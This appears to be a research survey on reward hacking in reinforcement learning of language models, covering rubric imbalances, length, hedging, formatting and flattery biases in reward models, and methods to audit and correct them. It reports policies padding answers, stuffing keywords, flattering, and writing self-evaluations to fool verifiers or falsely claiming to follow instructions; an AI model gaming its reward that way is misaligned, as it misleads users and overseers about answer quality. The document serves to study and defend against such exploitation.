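The link between presence criteria and worse answers is correlational. For the same prompt, the model's answers tended to be longer at points in training when they met more presence criteria (correlation 0.53). Meeting absence criteria was not correlated with length. These results fit the explanation, but nobody retrained the model on a more balanced rubric to see whether its answers stayed short.

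The judges were also models, instructed to rate a response that "lists many items but gets several wrong" below a shorter one that is fully accurate. Their instructions also defined factual correctness by the number of errors, so an answer almost three times as long would score lower even if the same proportion of its claims were false. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them. The fall of 0.85 in factual correctness may therefore be mostly another effect of length. A doctor who has to act on the answer may still care about the number of errors.

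All three judges agreed on the direction of the overall result, but its size varied with the questions. On HealthBench questions, the same policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24, and its answers lengthened less. In science, training with the strong verifier lowered the overall rating by 0.31, and the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons without rubrics. The researchers trained each combination once, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between runs.

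These results also make benchmark gains harder to interpret. The trained policy's HealthBench score rose by about ten points, but judges without rubrics preferred the original model's answers to the same questions somewhat more often. Presence criteria make up 76% of HealthBench's weight, so a policy can improve its score partly by including more. This also applies to the HealthBench gains in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

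### A rubric that rewards padding

An imbalance can favor the worse answer even when the verifier makes no mistakes. Suppose a rubric has nine presence criteria and one criterion for a fault, each with a weight of 1.

| Answer | Presence criteria met | Fault | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and accurate | 4 of 9 | avoided | (4 + 1) / 10 = 0.5 |
| Padded | 7 of 9 | committed | (7 + 0) / 10 = 0.7 |

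The padded answer loses one point for the fault but gains three for its extra content. If the reference policy gives each answer half the time, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives the padded answer 88% of the time.

Giving the fault more weight can reverse the ranking. If its weight is w, the short answer's reward is (4 + w) / (9 + w) and the padded answer's is 7 / (9 + w), so the short answer scores higher when w is greater than 3. At w = 5, the rewards are 0.64 and 0.50. But this only works for the fault listed in the rubric. If the padded answer has a different fault instead, both answers get the full w, and the padded one leads by three points whatever the weight.

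### Writing better criteria

The evidence that adding negative criteria fixes this problem is weak. Gunjal and colleagues included "pitfall" criteria in their rubrics, such as wrongly applying a rule about ionic compounds to boric acid. Removing all of these criteria left the policy's HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. The researchers suggest that a model writing a rubric struggles to predict which mistakes a policy will make, so its pitfalls may be too vague or irrelevant. HealthBench may also understate the benefit of avoiding faults, because it puts most of its weight on what a response includes.

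*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a study of coding agents, recommends that a negative criterion describe a fault the verifier can observe, such as an unsupported claim or a misleading edit, rather than only the lack of something good. For the egg question, "says that the egg is unsafe after ten minutes of boiling" is a usable criterion, while "is not very informative" repeats the original difficulty. The paper also advises against including both "runs targeted validation" and "does not run targeted validation" in a rubric, because that counts the same behavior twice.

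Some developers write rules aimed at reward hacking. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that compares pairs of its own responses using three kinds of rubric. One covers the values the company wants in its assistant, another is meant to prevent reward hacking, and the third, written by annotators, covers particular situations. During training, Moonshot kept updating the model's judgment using tasks with checkable answers. It also set a length limit for each type of task, and cut off and penalized responses that exceeded it.

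For complex instructions, Moonshot added a separate check for responses that falsely claim to have followed them. This is a risk with language-model verifiers, and Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which policies wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the verifier. Moonshot reports improvements in creative writing, reasoning and other areas, but credits them to the whole system, so the results don't show how much the rules against hacking contributed.

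Written rules can create a new bias. A rule against self-qualification, for example, would discourage empty phrases such as "as an AI, I may be mistaken", but it would also penalize a model for expressing justified doubt, which could favor confident answers. The rule would do more harm than good if raters then overlooked more errors, as crowdworkers did in a study by Hosking and colleagues when answers sounded authoritative. A better rule would penalize a disclaimer only when it says nothing specific to the question.

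### Attacking the rubric before training

Developers can also look for a rubric's weaknesses before the policy does. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, introduce a method called RubricArmor, which repeats these steps for up to seven rounds:

1. An attacking model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. The verifier checks that the response gets full reward, and a separate judge confirms the defect.
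3. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The method keeps the revision only if the bad response now loses reward and a reviewing model approves the change.

A rubric for a question about the capital of France might only check that the response names Paris. An attacker can then pass with a response that says Paris is the capital of France and is in Asia. The repaired rubric also checks the continent.

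The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics favored the better response 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that the same model wrote in one attempt. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad response, perhaps because some repairs addressed defects that didn't exist and penalized good responses. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria, so the gain came mostly from better criteria rather than more of them.

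The rubrics also improved training. Across three small policies and five measures, RubricArmor had the best result in 13 of 15 cases. Both exceptions involved the same seven-billion-parameter policy, where the best competing method won slightly more comparisons on AlpacaEval (40.0% against 39.6%) and on Arena-Hard. RubricArmor led on both after adjustments for length or style (33.6% against 31.9% on AlpacaEval), which suggests that the competing method gained more from length and formatting. This is indirect evidence about reward hacking, because the researchers didn't measure whether policies exploited the rubrics during training.

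### Updating criteria during training

A rubric that is hard to exploit early in training may become easier to exploit as the model changes. *AMARIS* (2026) describes a system in which a language model inspects responses during training for signs of exploitation, such as keyword stuffing, flattery and manipulation of length. It then decides whether a rubric needs a "patch" to stop an exploit or an "upgrade" to set a higher standard.

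Updating rubrics during training lets developers respond to faults that nobody predicted, but it also changes the target while the policy is learning. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, warn that updating rubrics together with the policy can create feedback loops and make the criteria drift. For example, if most responses become long, a model that writes new criteria from those responses may start to treat long answers as normal. Mahmoud and colleagues list updated rubrics and targeted negative criteria among the repairs that still need controlled tests. Keeping a fixed set of human judgments outside the loop would help a developer notice any drift.

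### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the criteria as written but ignores a random subset of them, usually 30–50%, at each training step. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards are comparable. Testing always uses the full rubric.

Randomly dropping criteria is meant to make tricks that depend on one criterion less reliable. Suppose two responses each lead their rivals by three points, one because of a single criterion with a weight of 3 and the other because of three criteria with a weight of 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, the first response loses its whole lead half the time, and the second loses it one time in eight. The average lead shrinks to 1.5 points in both cases, but the reward for the broader improvement is steadier. The researchers offer this as the intuition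 behind the method, not as a proven explanation.

They trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and tested them every 20 steps with a stronger judge from another company. Without dropout, the stronger judge's scores rose and then fell, while the verifier's scores kept rising. Late in training, the science policy's responses relied on repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the largest policy, which had eight billion parameters.

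| Test | Best score without dropout | Late average without dropout | Late average with about half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | 31.2% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| ResearchQA | 67.5% | 50.4% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. It raised the average score late in training by at most 3 points on HealthBench-Hard and 7 on ResearchQA at any model size. The best scores during training were similar with and without dropout. On ResearchQA, stopping the run without dropout at its best point would have helped much more than adding dropout and continuing.

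Dropping criteria independently can also leave near-duplicates in place. If three criteria require a clear structure in different words, and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together raises that chance to 50%. In the experiments, grouping further improved scores from the stronger judge in both subjects and at every model size.

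By contrast, giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the policy's current responses did worse than ordinary training, averaging 27.0% on HealthBench-Hard late in training compared with 28.2%. This weighting may concentrate the reward on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit.

Dropout doesn't correct an unbalanced rubric. In the example with nine presence criteria, the padded answer still scores higher on average when half the criteria are dropped, because its lead comes from several criteria.

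### Knowing when to stop

Answers often improve before they get worse, so a developer could stop training when quality peaks. The training reward can't be used to identify the peak, because under a weak verifier it keeps rising even as answers get worse. A panel of frontier models can identify it, but consulting the panel throughout training is expensive.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap. They show the policy the rubric, have it write responses, and then measure how likely it would be to write the same responses with and without the rubric in view:

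gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

A token is a word or part of a word. If the policy typically gives the next token a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is log(0.4 / 0.5), or about −0.22. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being given the rubric.

Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 or higher, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. With the weak verifiers, both peaked well before the end of training, while the training reward was highest at or near the end. The researchers could therefore have used the gap to decide when to stop training, without any outside judge.

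But the panel's reward still depends on the rubric, so the gap can't measure what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap was still closing at the final checkpoint, so a developer relying on it alone would have kept training, even though judges without rubrics preferred the original model to that checkpoint on 78.4% of prompts.

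## Testing a reward model for reliance on length, hedging and tone

Before training a policy on a learned reward, a developer can measure the reward model's reliance on each surface marker, meaning how much the score depends on that marker. To do this, the developer scores an audit set, a fixed collection of responses that the policy in training did not write. The test needs only responses and their scores, so it works for a reward based on overall comparisons, attribute scores or a rubric.

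### How markers get into a reward

Length is easy to learn, so a reward model can come to rely on it even when the preference data favors longer responses only slightly. In the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied, always picking the longer response would have matched the recorded preference 56% of the time for web questions, 60% for technical questions and 63% for dialogue. The researchers tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses in each pair during training. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. The pairs it ranked confidently and correctly were mostly ones where the preferred response was longer. When it was confidently wrong, it had nearly always favored the longer response.

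Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with a formula that depends only on length:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

The table shows how often simulated annotators, which were language models, preferred each method's responses to those of the starting model.

| Method | Web questions | Technical questions | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
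| Training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight responses, no training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Training on length alone reproduced nearly all of the gain. But the annotators were responding to more than word count. On web questions, the policy trained on length did about as well as the one trained on the learned reward, though its responses averaged 118 tokens rather than 230. Picking the longest of eight responses gave 141 tokens and no gain. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty prevented repetitive filler, so the policy had to become more descriptive to write more. Without the penalty, most of the gain disappeared for dialogue and half of it for web questions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the policy learned little from these 2023 reward models that it couldn't have learned from a word count, though it does little to show that length is all people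 want.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, deliberately biased reward models toward formatting to see how little data that takes. They removed every training pair that contained bold text or lists, then added a few pairs in which the preferred response had this formatting and the rejected one was the same response without it. They tested each reward model on 200 new pairs that also differed only in formatting. A reward model with no preference would favor the formatted version half the time.

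| Biased pairs added to the data | Favors bold text | Favors lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Such pairs may be unusually powerful because formatting is the only thing a model can learn from them, whereas in ordinary data the same preference is mixed with differences in content. Still, a few hundred pairs from one annotator who likes lists could plausibly have a similar effect. The policies that Zhang and colleagues trained on the biased rewards used more bold text and lists, and the effect was stronger when the reward model kept scoring the policy's new responses during training.

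Asking about specific attributes only partly protects against a bias toward formatting. When GPT-4 gave overall verdicts for the AlpacaEval benchmark, bold text was 2.5 times as common in the responses it preferred as in those it rejected. For another dataset, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately, and bold text was only 1.2 times as common in the preferred responses. Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller difference to the specific questions. But lists were 1.24 times as common in the preferred responses in both datasets.

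Their results were just as mixed for ArmoRM, the reward model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues built from 19 attribute scores. ArmoRM scored the version with a list higher in 50.5% of pairs, almost exactly the ideal, but scored the version with bold text higher in 98%. It also tended to give lower scores to responses with links, exclamation marks or an affirmative tone. Developers who train on named attributes therefore still need to test every marker.

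### Building pairs that differ in one marker

The obvious test is to compare the average score of responses that have a marker with the average of those that don't. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, explain why this misleads. If the negative reviews in a dataset also have more typos, a reward model that dislikes typos will appear to dislike negativity. A better test compares two versions of the same response:

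1. Take a response whose correctness is known, and make a second version that differs only in the marker.
2. Check that nothing else changed.
3. Write down the order in which an unbiased reward model would rank the versions.
4. Score them, and count how often the reward model breaks that order.

Formatting is the easiest marker to isolate. *SteerRM* (2026) has a language model write a response in Markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold text, and then delete only the markup. Automatic pattern checks confirm that one version has markup and the other has none, and the researchers read 50 random pairs to check that the content was the same.

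Tone is harder to isolate because it affects many words at once. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a set of training pairs in which one response was more polite. The polite response was also 29% longer, contained 37% more hedging words, and had an exclamation mark in 41% of pairs, while the other response never had one. A preference for the polite responses could have come from any of these differences. Measuring length and counting hedges and punctuation marks in both responses takes little effort and catches this problem.

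Counting can't catch everything that a rewrite changes, so Reber and colleagues rewrite each response twice. To test hedging on a blunt response, a language model first adds the hedging and then removes it again. The test compares those two versions and ignores the original:

effect of marker = average of [R(rewritten with marker) − R(rewritten without marker)]

Suppose a reward model subtracts 0.5 points for hedging and adds 0.8 for fixing typos, and the rewriting model always fixes typos. If a blunt original has typos, its hedged rewrite scores 0.3 points higher (−0.5 + 0.8), which wrongly suggests that hedging raises the score. Rewriting the hedged version to be blunt again gives a blunt version without typos. The hedged version scores 0.5 points lower than this second rewrite, which is the correct effect of hedging.

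The correction works if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and the reward model simply adds their effect to that of the marker. Length probably violates the first condition, because a model tends to add claims when told to lengthen an answer and delete them when told to shorten one. For length, someone still has to compare the content of the two versions.

Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty. A measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points with 100 pairs, and about three with 1,000.

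*Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes one ready-made test, RM-Bench, which has correct and incorrect responses in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. A simple measure of a reward model's reliance on style is how much its accuracy drops from the easy setting, where the correct response is the more elaborate one, to the hard setting.

Tests can also use natural responses instead of artificial rewrites. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a set of 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, and the other response was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown. A reward model that always favored the shorter response would get a perfect score on this set, so a fair test also needs a matching set in which people preferred the longer response.

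### Using regression instead

A developer with many scored responses can also estimate reliance without rewriting anything. For two responses to the same prompt, the regression is

score gap = a × quality gap + sum of (b × marker gap) + noise

Each marker has its own b, which measures how much the reward model relies on it. This method is much like the analysis of PRISM ratings, except that it predicts a reward model's scores instead of a person's. It covers many markers at once and uses real model responses.

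The regression also needs a good measure of quality. If the measure misses some of the useful content in longer responses, the regression attributes the reward for that content to length. The effects of markers that usually appear together, such as lists and length, are hard to separate. Opposite effects can also cancel out in a single weight. If a reward model adds a point for a hundred useful words and subtracts one for a hundred words of padding, and both are equally common, the estimated weight for length is zero.

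Simple correlations can also mislead when they pool responses to different prompts. If answers to questions that call for more length tend to score higher, length will correlate with reward even if it doesn't affect the reward model's scores among answers to the same question.

### Length

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran controlled tests on five reward models. One, from 2023, is based on DeBERTa, an older type of language model. The other four are newer and ranked at or near the top of RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench.

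For the length test, the researchers used grade-school math problems, where an answer can get longer without becoming more correct. A small language model supplied correct answers averaging 171 words and incorrect ones averaging 184, then expanded the correct answers to an average of 477 words. A reward model that doesn't rely on length should choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often before and after the expansion.

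| Reward model | Chooses concise correct answer | Chooses verbose correct answer | Correlation of score with length on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |

The DeBERTa model could not tell correct answers from incorrect ones when they were of similar length, but it chose the correct answer 84% of the time when that answer was much longer. It would therefore score well on a benchmark whose correct answers happened to be long.

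The four newer models had the opposite problem, a bias against long answers. With AllenAI's model, a wrong answer beat the concise correct answer on 19% of problems and the verbose correct answer on 44%. The developers of these models had curated their training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. This is overcorrection, where removing a marker's influence starts to penalize real quality.

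Part of the penalty may be due to any clumsy or mistaken steps in the expanded answers, which came from a small model prompted to add explanation and context. The test also had no verbose incorrect answers, so it doesn't directly show how often the DeBERTa model would choose a long wrong answer over a short correct one.

The last column shows that all five models' scores rise with length on RewardBench 2, including the four that penalized verbosity in the controlled test. This correlation can mislead because it pools different prompts and doesn't hold quality fixed. A developer who looked only at it might add a length penalty to a reward model that already penalizes length too much.

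### Hedging and stated confidence

Hedging is useful when it matches how likely an answer is to be right. For hedging, Fein and colleagues therefore specify an order that depends on correctness:

correct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ incorrect but hedged ≥ incorrect

The hedged versions begin "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", and the blunt ones begin "The answer is". A reward model should score the blunt version higher when the answer is correct and the hedged version higher when it is incorrect. Only a reward model that takes correctness into account can get both comparisons right, because one that always penalizes hedging fails on the incorrect answers and one that always rewards it fails on the correct answers. The test therefore needs to include both.

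The table averages the results over four sets of questions on math, general knowledge and reasoning.

| Reward model | Hedged correct answer beats blunt wrong one | Hedged wrong answer beats blunt wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 40% | 34% | 9 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 28% | 5% | 31 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 53% | 13% | 23 points |
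| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52% | 26% | 23 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 46% | 5% | 27 points |

Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. Three of the five models scored the blunt wrong answer above the hedged correct one more often than the reverse. When both answers were wrong, all five usually scored the blunt one higher, although AllenAI's model scored the hedged one higher on one of the four sets.

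The penalty for hedging also depended little on whether a reward model got the question right. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the blunt version of the correct answer above the hedged version 93–100% of the time on questions it got right and 87–100% of the time on questions it got wrong, depending on the set.

A little arithmetic shows what a policy would learn from this. Suppose hedging costs c points when the answer is right and gains g points when it is wrong. If the policy has a probability p of being right, hedging changes its expected reward by

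(1 − p) × g − p × c

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right, and hedging it gains g points if it is wrong and loses c points if it is right. Hedging then raises the expected score when p is below g / (g + c). If g and c are equal, the policy should hedge whenever the answer is more likely wrong than right. If g is three times c, it should hedge when p is below 75%. But if a reward model also takes points off for hedging a wrong answer, g is negative, and hedging lowers the score however doubtful the answer is. The measured win rates show only the direction of each change in score, not its size. Still, when hedging nearly always lowers the score, training on that score gives a policy no incentive to admit doubt.

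The test added a single phrase to short answers. A reward model might score answers differently if they contained a specific caveat, such as a warning that a study had only twenty participants. Developers who want careful answers should test the kinds of caveats they hope to see.

Reward models also favor responses that state high numerical confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added a random confidence score, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10), to paired responses from RewardBench. When two copies of a response differed only in that number, the reward models consistently favored the copy with the higher one, even if the response was the worse of its pair. When the better response had low confidence and the worse one had high confidence, the models chose the worse response much more often than they did without the confidence scores. The models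 tested included ArmoRM, which scores 19 attributes, so scoring many attributes did not prevent this either.

Leng and colleagues also found that language models gave a range of confidence scores before preference training but mostly high ones afterward. This fits the bias in the reward models, though higher confidence doesn't always mean worse calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. When the researchers trained a Llama model with ordinary reinforcement learning, its calibration error on direct answers fell on four of six benchmarks. Its accuracy rose on all four, which may have brought it closer to its stated confidence.

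Fein and colleagues ran a related test with the confidence labels "low", "medium" and "high". They measured whether a reward model favored higher confidence on the questions it could answer correctly. The correlation was 0.35 for the best model, between 0.07 and 0.27 for the other newer ones, and practically zero for DeBERTa. The newer models therefore favored confidence somewhat more when it was justified, but for most of them the effect was small.

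### Jargon, vagueness and flattery

For tone, there is often no correct answer to compare against, so a test needs people's judgments. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five markers: length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. By vagueness they mean touching on many topics without saying anything specific. For each marker, they rewrote responses to 100 questions using Reber and colleagues' two-step method. Three people compared the two versions, and the majority decided. The researchers then calculated two figures:

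- **Skew** is the share of pairs in which the version with more of the marker wins.
- **Miscalibration** is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the majority of people choose differently.

Four reward models trained on the same collection of preference data favored the longer version in 60% of pairs, while people favored it in 34%. For jargon, the figures were 48% and 21%. The reward models favored vague responses about 61% of the time, and they disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs for both vagueness and jargon. Miscalibration averaged 39% across all five markers.

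The reward models favored jargon in 48% of pairs, more than twice as often as people did. They favored lists in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did. Comparing these rates with 50% rather than with people's choices would have made the models look neutral about jargon and extremely biased toward lists.

A reward model can match people's average preference and still disagree with them on many individual pairs. People favored the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models did so slightly less often. But the models disagreed with people on 41% of pairs, not much better than the 50% expected if their choices were unrelated.

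Some of that disagreement arises because the people disagreed with each other. Bharadwaj and colleagues score a unanimous vote as full agreement and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. On that scale, three people choosing at random would average 75%, or slightly less if they sometimes called a tie. Agreement was 72% for length and 74% for sycophancy, so the majority vote on any one of those pairs means little, and even an excellent reward model would often disagree with it. Averages over all the pairs are more reliable, and they show that people liked padding much less than the reward models did. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 86%, but three of the researchers judged those pairs themselves and knew what they were testing.

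The training data offers a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response used a list, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it won 54.4%. Jargon may come with expertise in ordinary responses, but rewriting a plain answer in technical language adds only the jargon, and people rejected most of those rewrites. The reward models had learned an association that held in their training data, and they still applied it to the rewrites, where the reason for it was gone.

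When used as judges, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro favored the more flattering version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people favored it in about half.

Questions with correct answers can also be used to test whether a reward model favors agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a message in which the user suggested an answer. When the suggestion was wrong, the five models favored agreeing with it on 24–63% of questions, when the ideal rate is zero. The newer models generally did better than DeBERTa, but AllenAI's did only slightly better, at 58%.

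A checklist of length, hedging and formatting would miss aspects of style that have no convenient name. Fein and colleagues measured one of these, how typical each response was of a particular language model's writing compared with that of nine others. Its correlation with reward was weak on average, at about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

### When a marker should count

In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, people who compared padded answers with shorter versions preferred the shorter one about two times in three. PRISM participants, who read answers of about 57 words, gave length more weight than any other feature. The two results are compatible if people want more content but dislike extra words that add none. A reward model that ignored length would be right about the first group's pairs, and could misjudge the second group's only if it also missed the additional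 content.

In practice, reward models miss some content, and a marker is then useful evidence. Suppose 60% of good answers to some kind of question contain a list, and 40% of bad ones do. If a reward model can't judge the content at all, a list multiplies the odds that the answer is good by 1.5, so the model predicts best by adding log 1.5, or 0.41 points, for a list. It will then fail a controlled-pair test, even though it is making the best use of the information available to it.

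However, a policy trained on that score can add a list to every answer, good or bad. A list then no longer indicates quality, but the reward model still adds 0.41 points for it. So a marker can deserve some weight when a reward model predicts people's choices and less when a policy optimizes against that model. Making the reward model better at judging content reduces the conflict, because it then relies less on the marker.

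The right target therefore depends on the marker:

- **Length** should not change whether a correct answer beats an incorrect one. Beyond that, extra text should count for as much as its content is worth to the person asking.
- **Hedging** should lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of an incorrect one.
- **Formatting** can follow people's preferences for each type of question, since a list suits a set of steps better than it suits condolences.
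- **Flattery** needs a stricter standard than people's ratings. Kirk and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations, so a reward model that matched those ratings would teach flattery.

The same caution applies to a confident tone, because the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study overlooked errors in authoritative answers. It is safer to use responses whose errors experts have already found, and to check that the reward model penalizes those errors whatever the tone.

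An audit set also needs questions where the response with the marker is the better one. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of two methods that made reward depend less on length. Both methods lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the error rate on prompts where annotators had preferred the longer response. Both would have looked like improvements on a test made up only of padded answers.

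## Removing surface markers from the reward

A developer who finds that a reward model relies too much on length or tone can try to correct it before training a policy. The developer can change the training pairs, the reward model's design, its internal activations or its final score. These methods require different labels, and each depends on an assumption about how the marker relates to real quality.

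### Changing the training pairs

If responses with a marker usually win in the preference data, a developer can add pairs in which they lose. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for the five markers they had tested. They took existing pairs in which neither response had the marker, used GPT-4o to rewrite the losing response to add it, and kept the original winner. They then fine-tuned reward models on these pairs, mixed with ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers.

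The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% of pairs to 32.5%, and their RewardBench scores hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose by 4.7 points for lists and 3.8 for flattery. The original models had not overvalued lists or flattery. In every new pair, the rejected response was the one with the marker, so training on these pairs teaches a model to penalize the marker even if it had not overvalued it.

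A milder way to teach a reward model to ignore surface markers is to label some pairs as ties. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) describes a method called CROME that adds two kinds of pairs to the training data. In some pairs, the responses differ in an attribute that should matter, such as factuality, and the better response is labeled the winner. In others, the responses differ mainly in surface markers, and the pair is labeled a tie. If a tie counts as half a win for each response, the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.81 when they differ by one point, so training pushes the two scores together.

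CROME has a language model list the attributes that ought to matter for a question and bases all its edits on that list, so it doesn't need a list of surface markers. Here, naming attributes helps prevent the reward model from learning surface markers because the names define what should count. But if the list leaves out something people value, a pair that differs in that quality could be labeled a tie, and the reward model would learn to ignore that quality.

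*RRM* (2024) separates signals that depend on the prompt from artifacts that don't, and adds training examples that weaken the link between artifacts and winning comparisons. For example, a plain answer to the user's question should beat a polished answer to a different question. The paper reports more accurate reward models and better policies. According to *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026), *RRM* weakens the influence of irrelevant features, while CROME strengthens that of relevant ones. However, many surface markers do depend on the prompt. For example, lists suit recipes, but a reward model may still overvalue them there.

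In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) look for pairs of answers in which length alone seems to have determined the reward model's ranking. Suppose the model scores a long answer A above a short answer B. GPT-4o-mini writes several versions of A or B with the same meaning but a different length. If the ranking reverses in more than half of the comparisons, the method attributes the original ranking to length. It then adds a training pair in which B is labeled better than a version of A that is about as short as B. It also adds pairs of equal length in which the original answer is labeled better than a version with worse content.

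By this test, length determined the winner in 47% of 49,861 pairs, all selected because the longer response had won. A policy trained on the corrected reward wrote answers averaging 1,118 characters, compared with 2,048 for one trained on the original reward, and won more often against a Llama 2 model (32.6% compared with 28.5%).

The correction raised the reward model's accuracy from 25% to 49% on pairs where people had preferred a much shorter answer, and raised its RewardBench average from 49% to 51%, but guessing would score 50% on both. Its accuracy on RewardBench's chat questions fell from 72% to 49%. The correction removed the preference for length but left little ability to rank answers, so the policy may have improved mainly because the reward stopped encouraging longer answers. The new labels also come from a reward model's reversals rather than from people, and if shortening A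 removed a useful fact, B may have deserved to win.

### Giving length its own output

*ODIN* (2024) is an early and influential attempt to separate length from quality in the reward model. The model has two outputs, or heads, both trained on the same human comparisons. An additional loss trains one head to capture length and the other to capture quality independent of length. The developer uses only the quality head during reinforcement learning.

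*ODIN* measures dependence on length by linear correlation, which can miss a curved relationship. Suppose a reward model adds one point for medium-length answers and nothing for short or long ones. If the three lengths are evenly spaced and equally common, the correlation is zero, but a policy can still raise its reward by writing medium-length answers to every question. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, saw a similar pattern when they used reward models to choose the best of eight responses. *ODIN* chose fewer very long responses than an ordinary reward model did, but mostly replaced them with medium-length ones.

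### Correcting the finished score

The simplest correction charges a fixed price for length:

corrected score = score − α × length

A fixed penalty on length needs no labels and no retraining. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested a penalty of 0.001 points per character, so 1,000 extra characters lowered a response's score by one point. They had two reward models pick the best and worst of five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts. Without the penalty, the best response was longer than the worst in 55% of cases for one reward model and 63% for the other. With the penalty, these figures fell to 26% and 41%. The same penalty had different effects partly because reward models' scores have no common scale.

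*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates the price from the scores themselves. It assumes that each score is the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on length, and works as follows:

1. Score a large set of responses and record their lengths.
2. For a given length, take the responses closest to it and fit a straight line to their scores, giving the nearest ones the most weight.
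3. Read the typical score for that length off the line, and subtract it from the response's score.

Suppose 500-character answers typically score 0.5 and 1,500-character answers typically score 1.5. A 500-character answer that scores 0.9 is 0.4 above the typical score for its length, while a 1,500-character answer that scores 1.7 is only 0.2 above. After the correction, the short answer ranks higher despite its lower original score. Because the fit is repeated at each length, the typical scores don't have to follow a straight line.

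Zhao and colleagues also fit a curve, but use it to retrain the reward model. A small network sees only a response's length and learns to predict its score. The reward model then trains on

loss = |correlation between its score and the network's prediction| + Bradley-Terry loss

The two models take turns training, eight steps at a time, so the network can detect any remaining dependence on length. In the data, the fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened. A fixed penalty per word would therefore penalize long answers too much, because the bias adds little to their reward beyond that point.

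The table shows how often each reward model agreed with human preferences.

| Reward model | Preferred response is longer | Preferred response is shorter | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| Fixed length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 70.5% |
| *ODIN* | 78.6% | 59.5% | 70.1% |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% |

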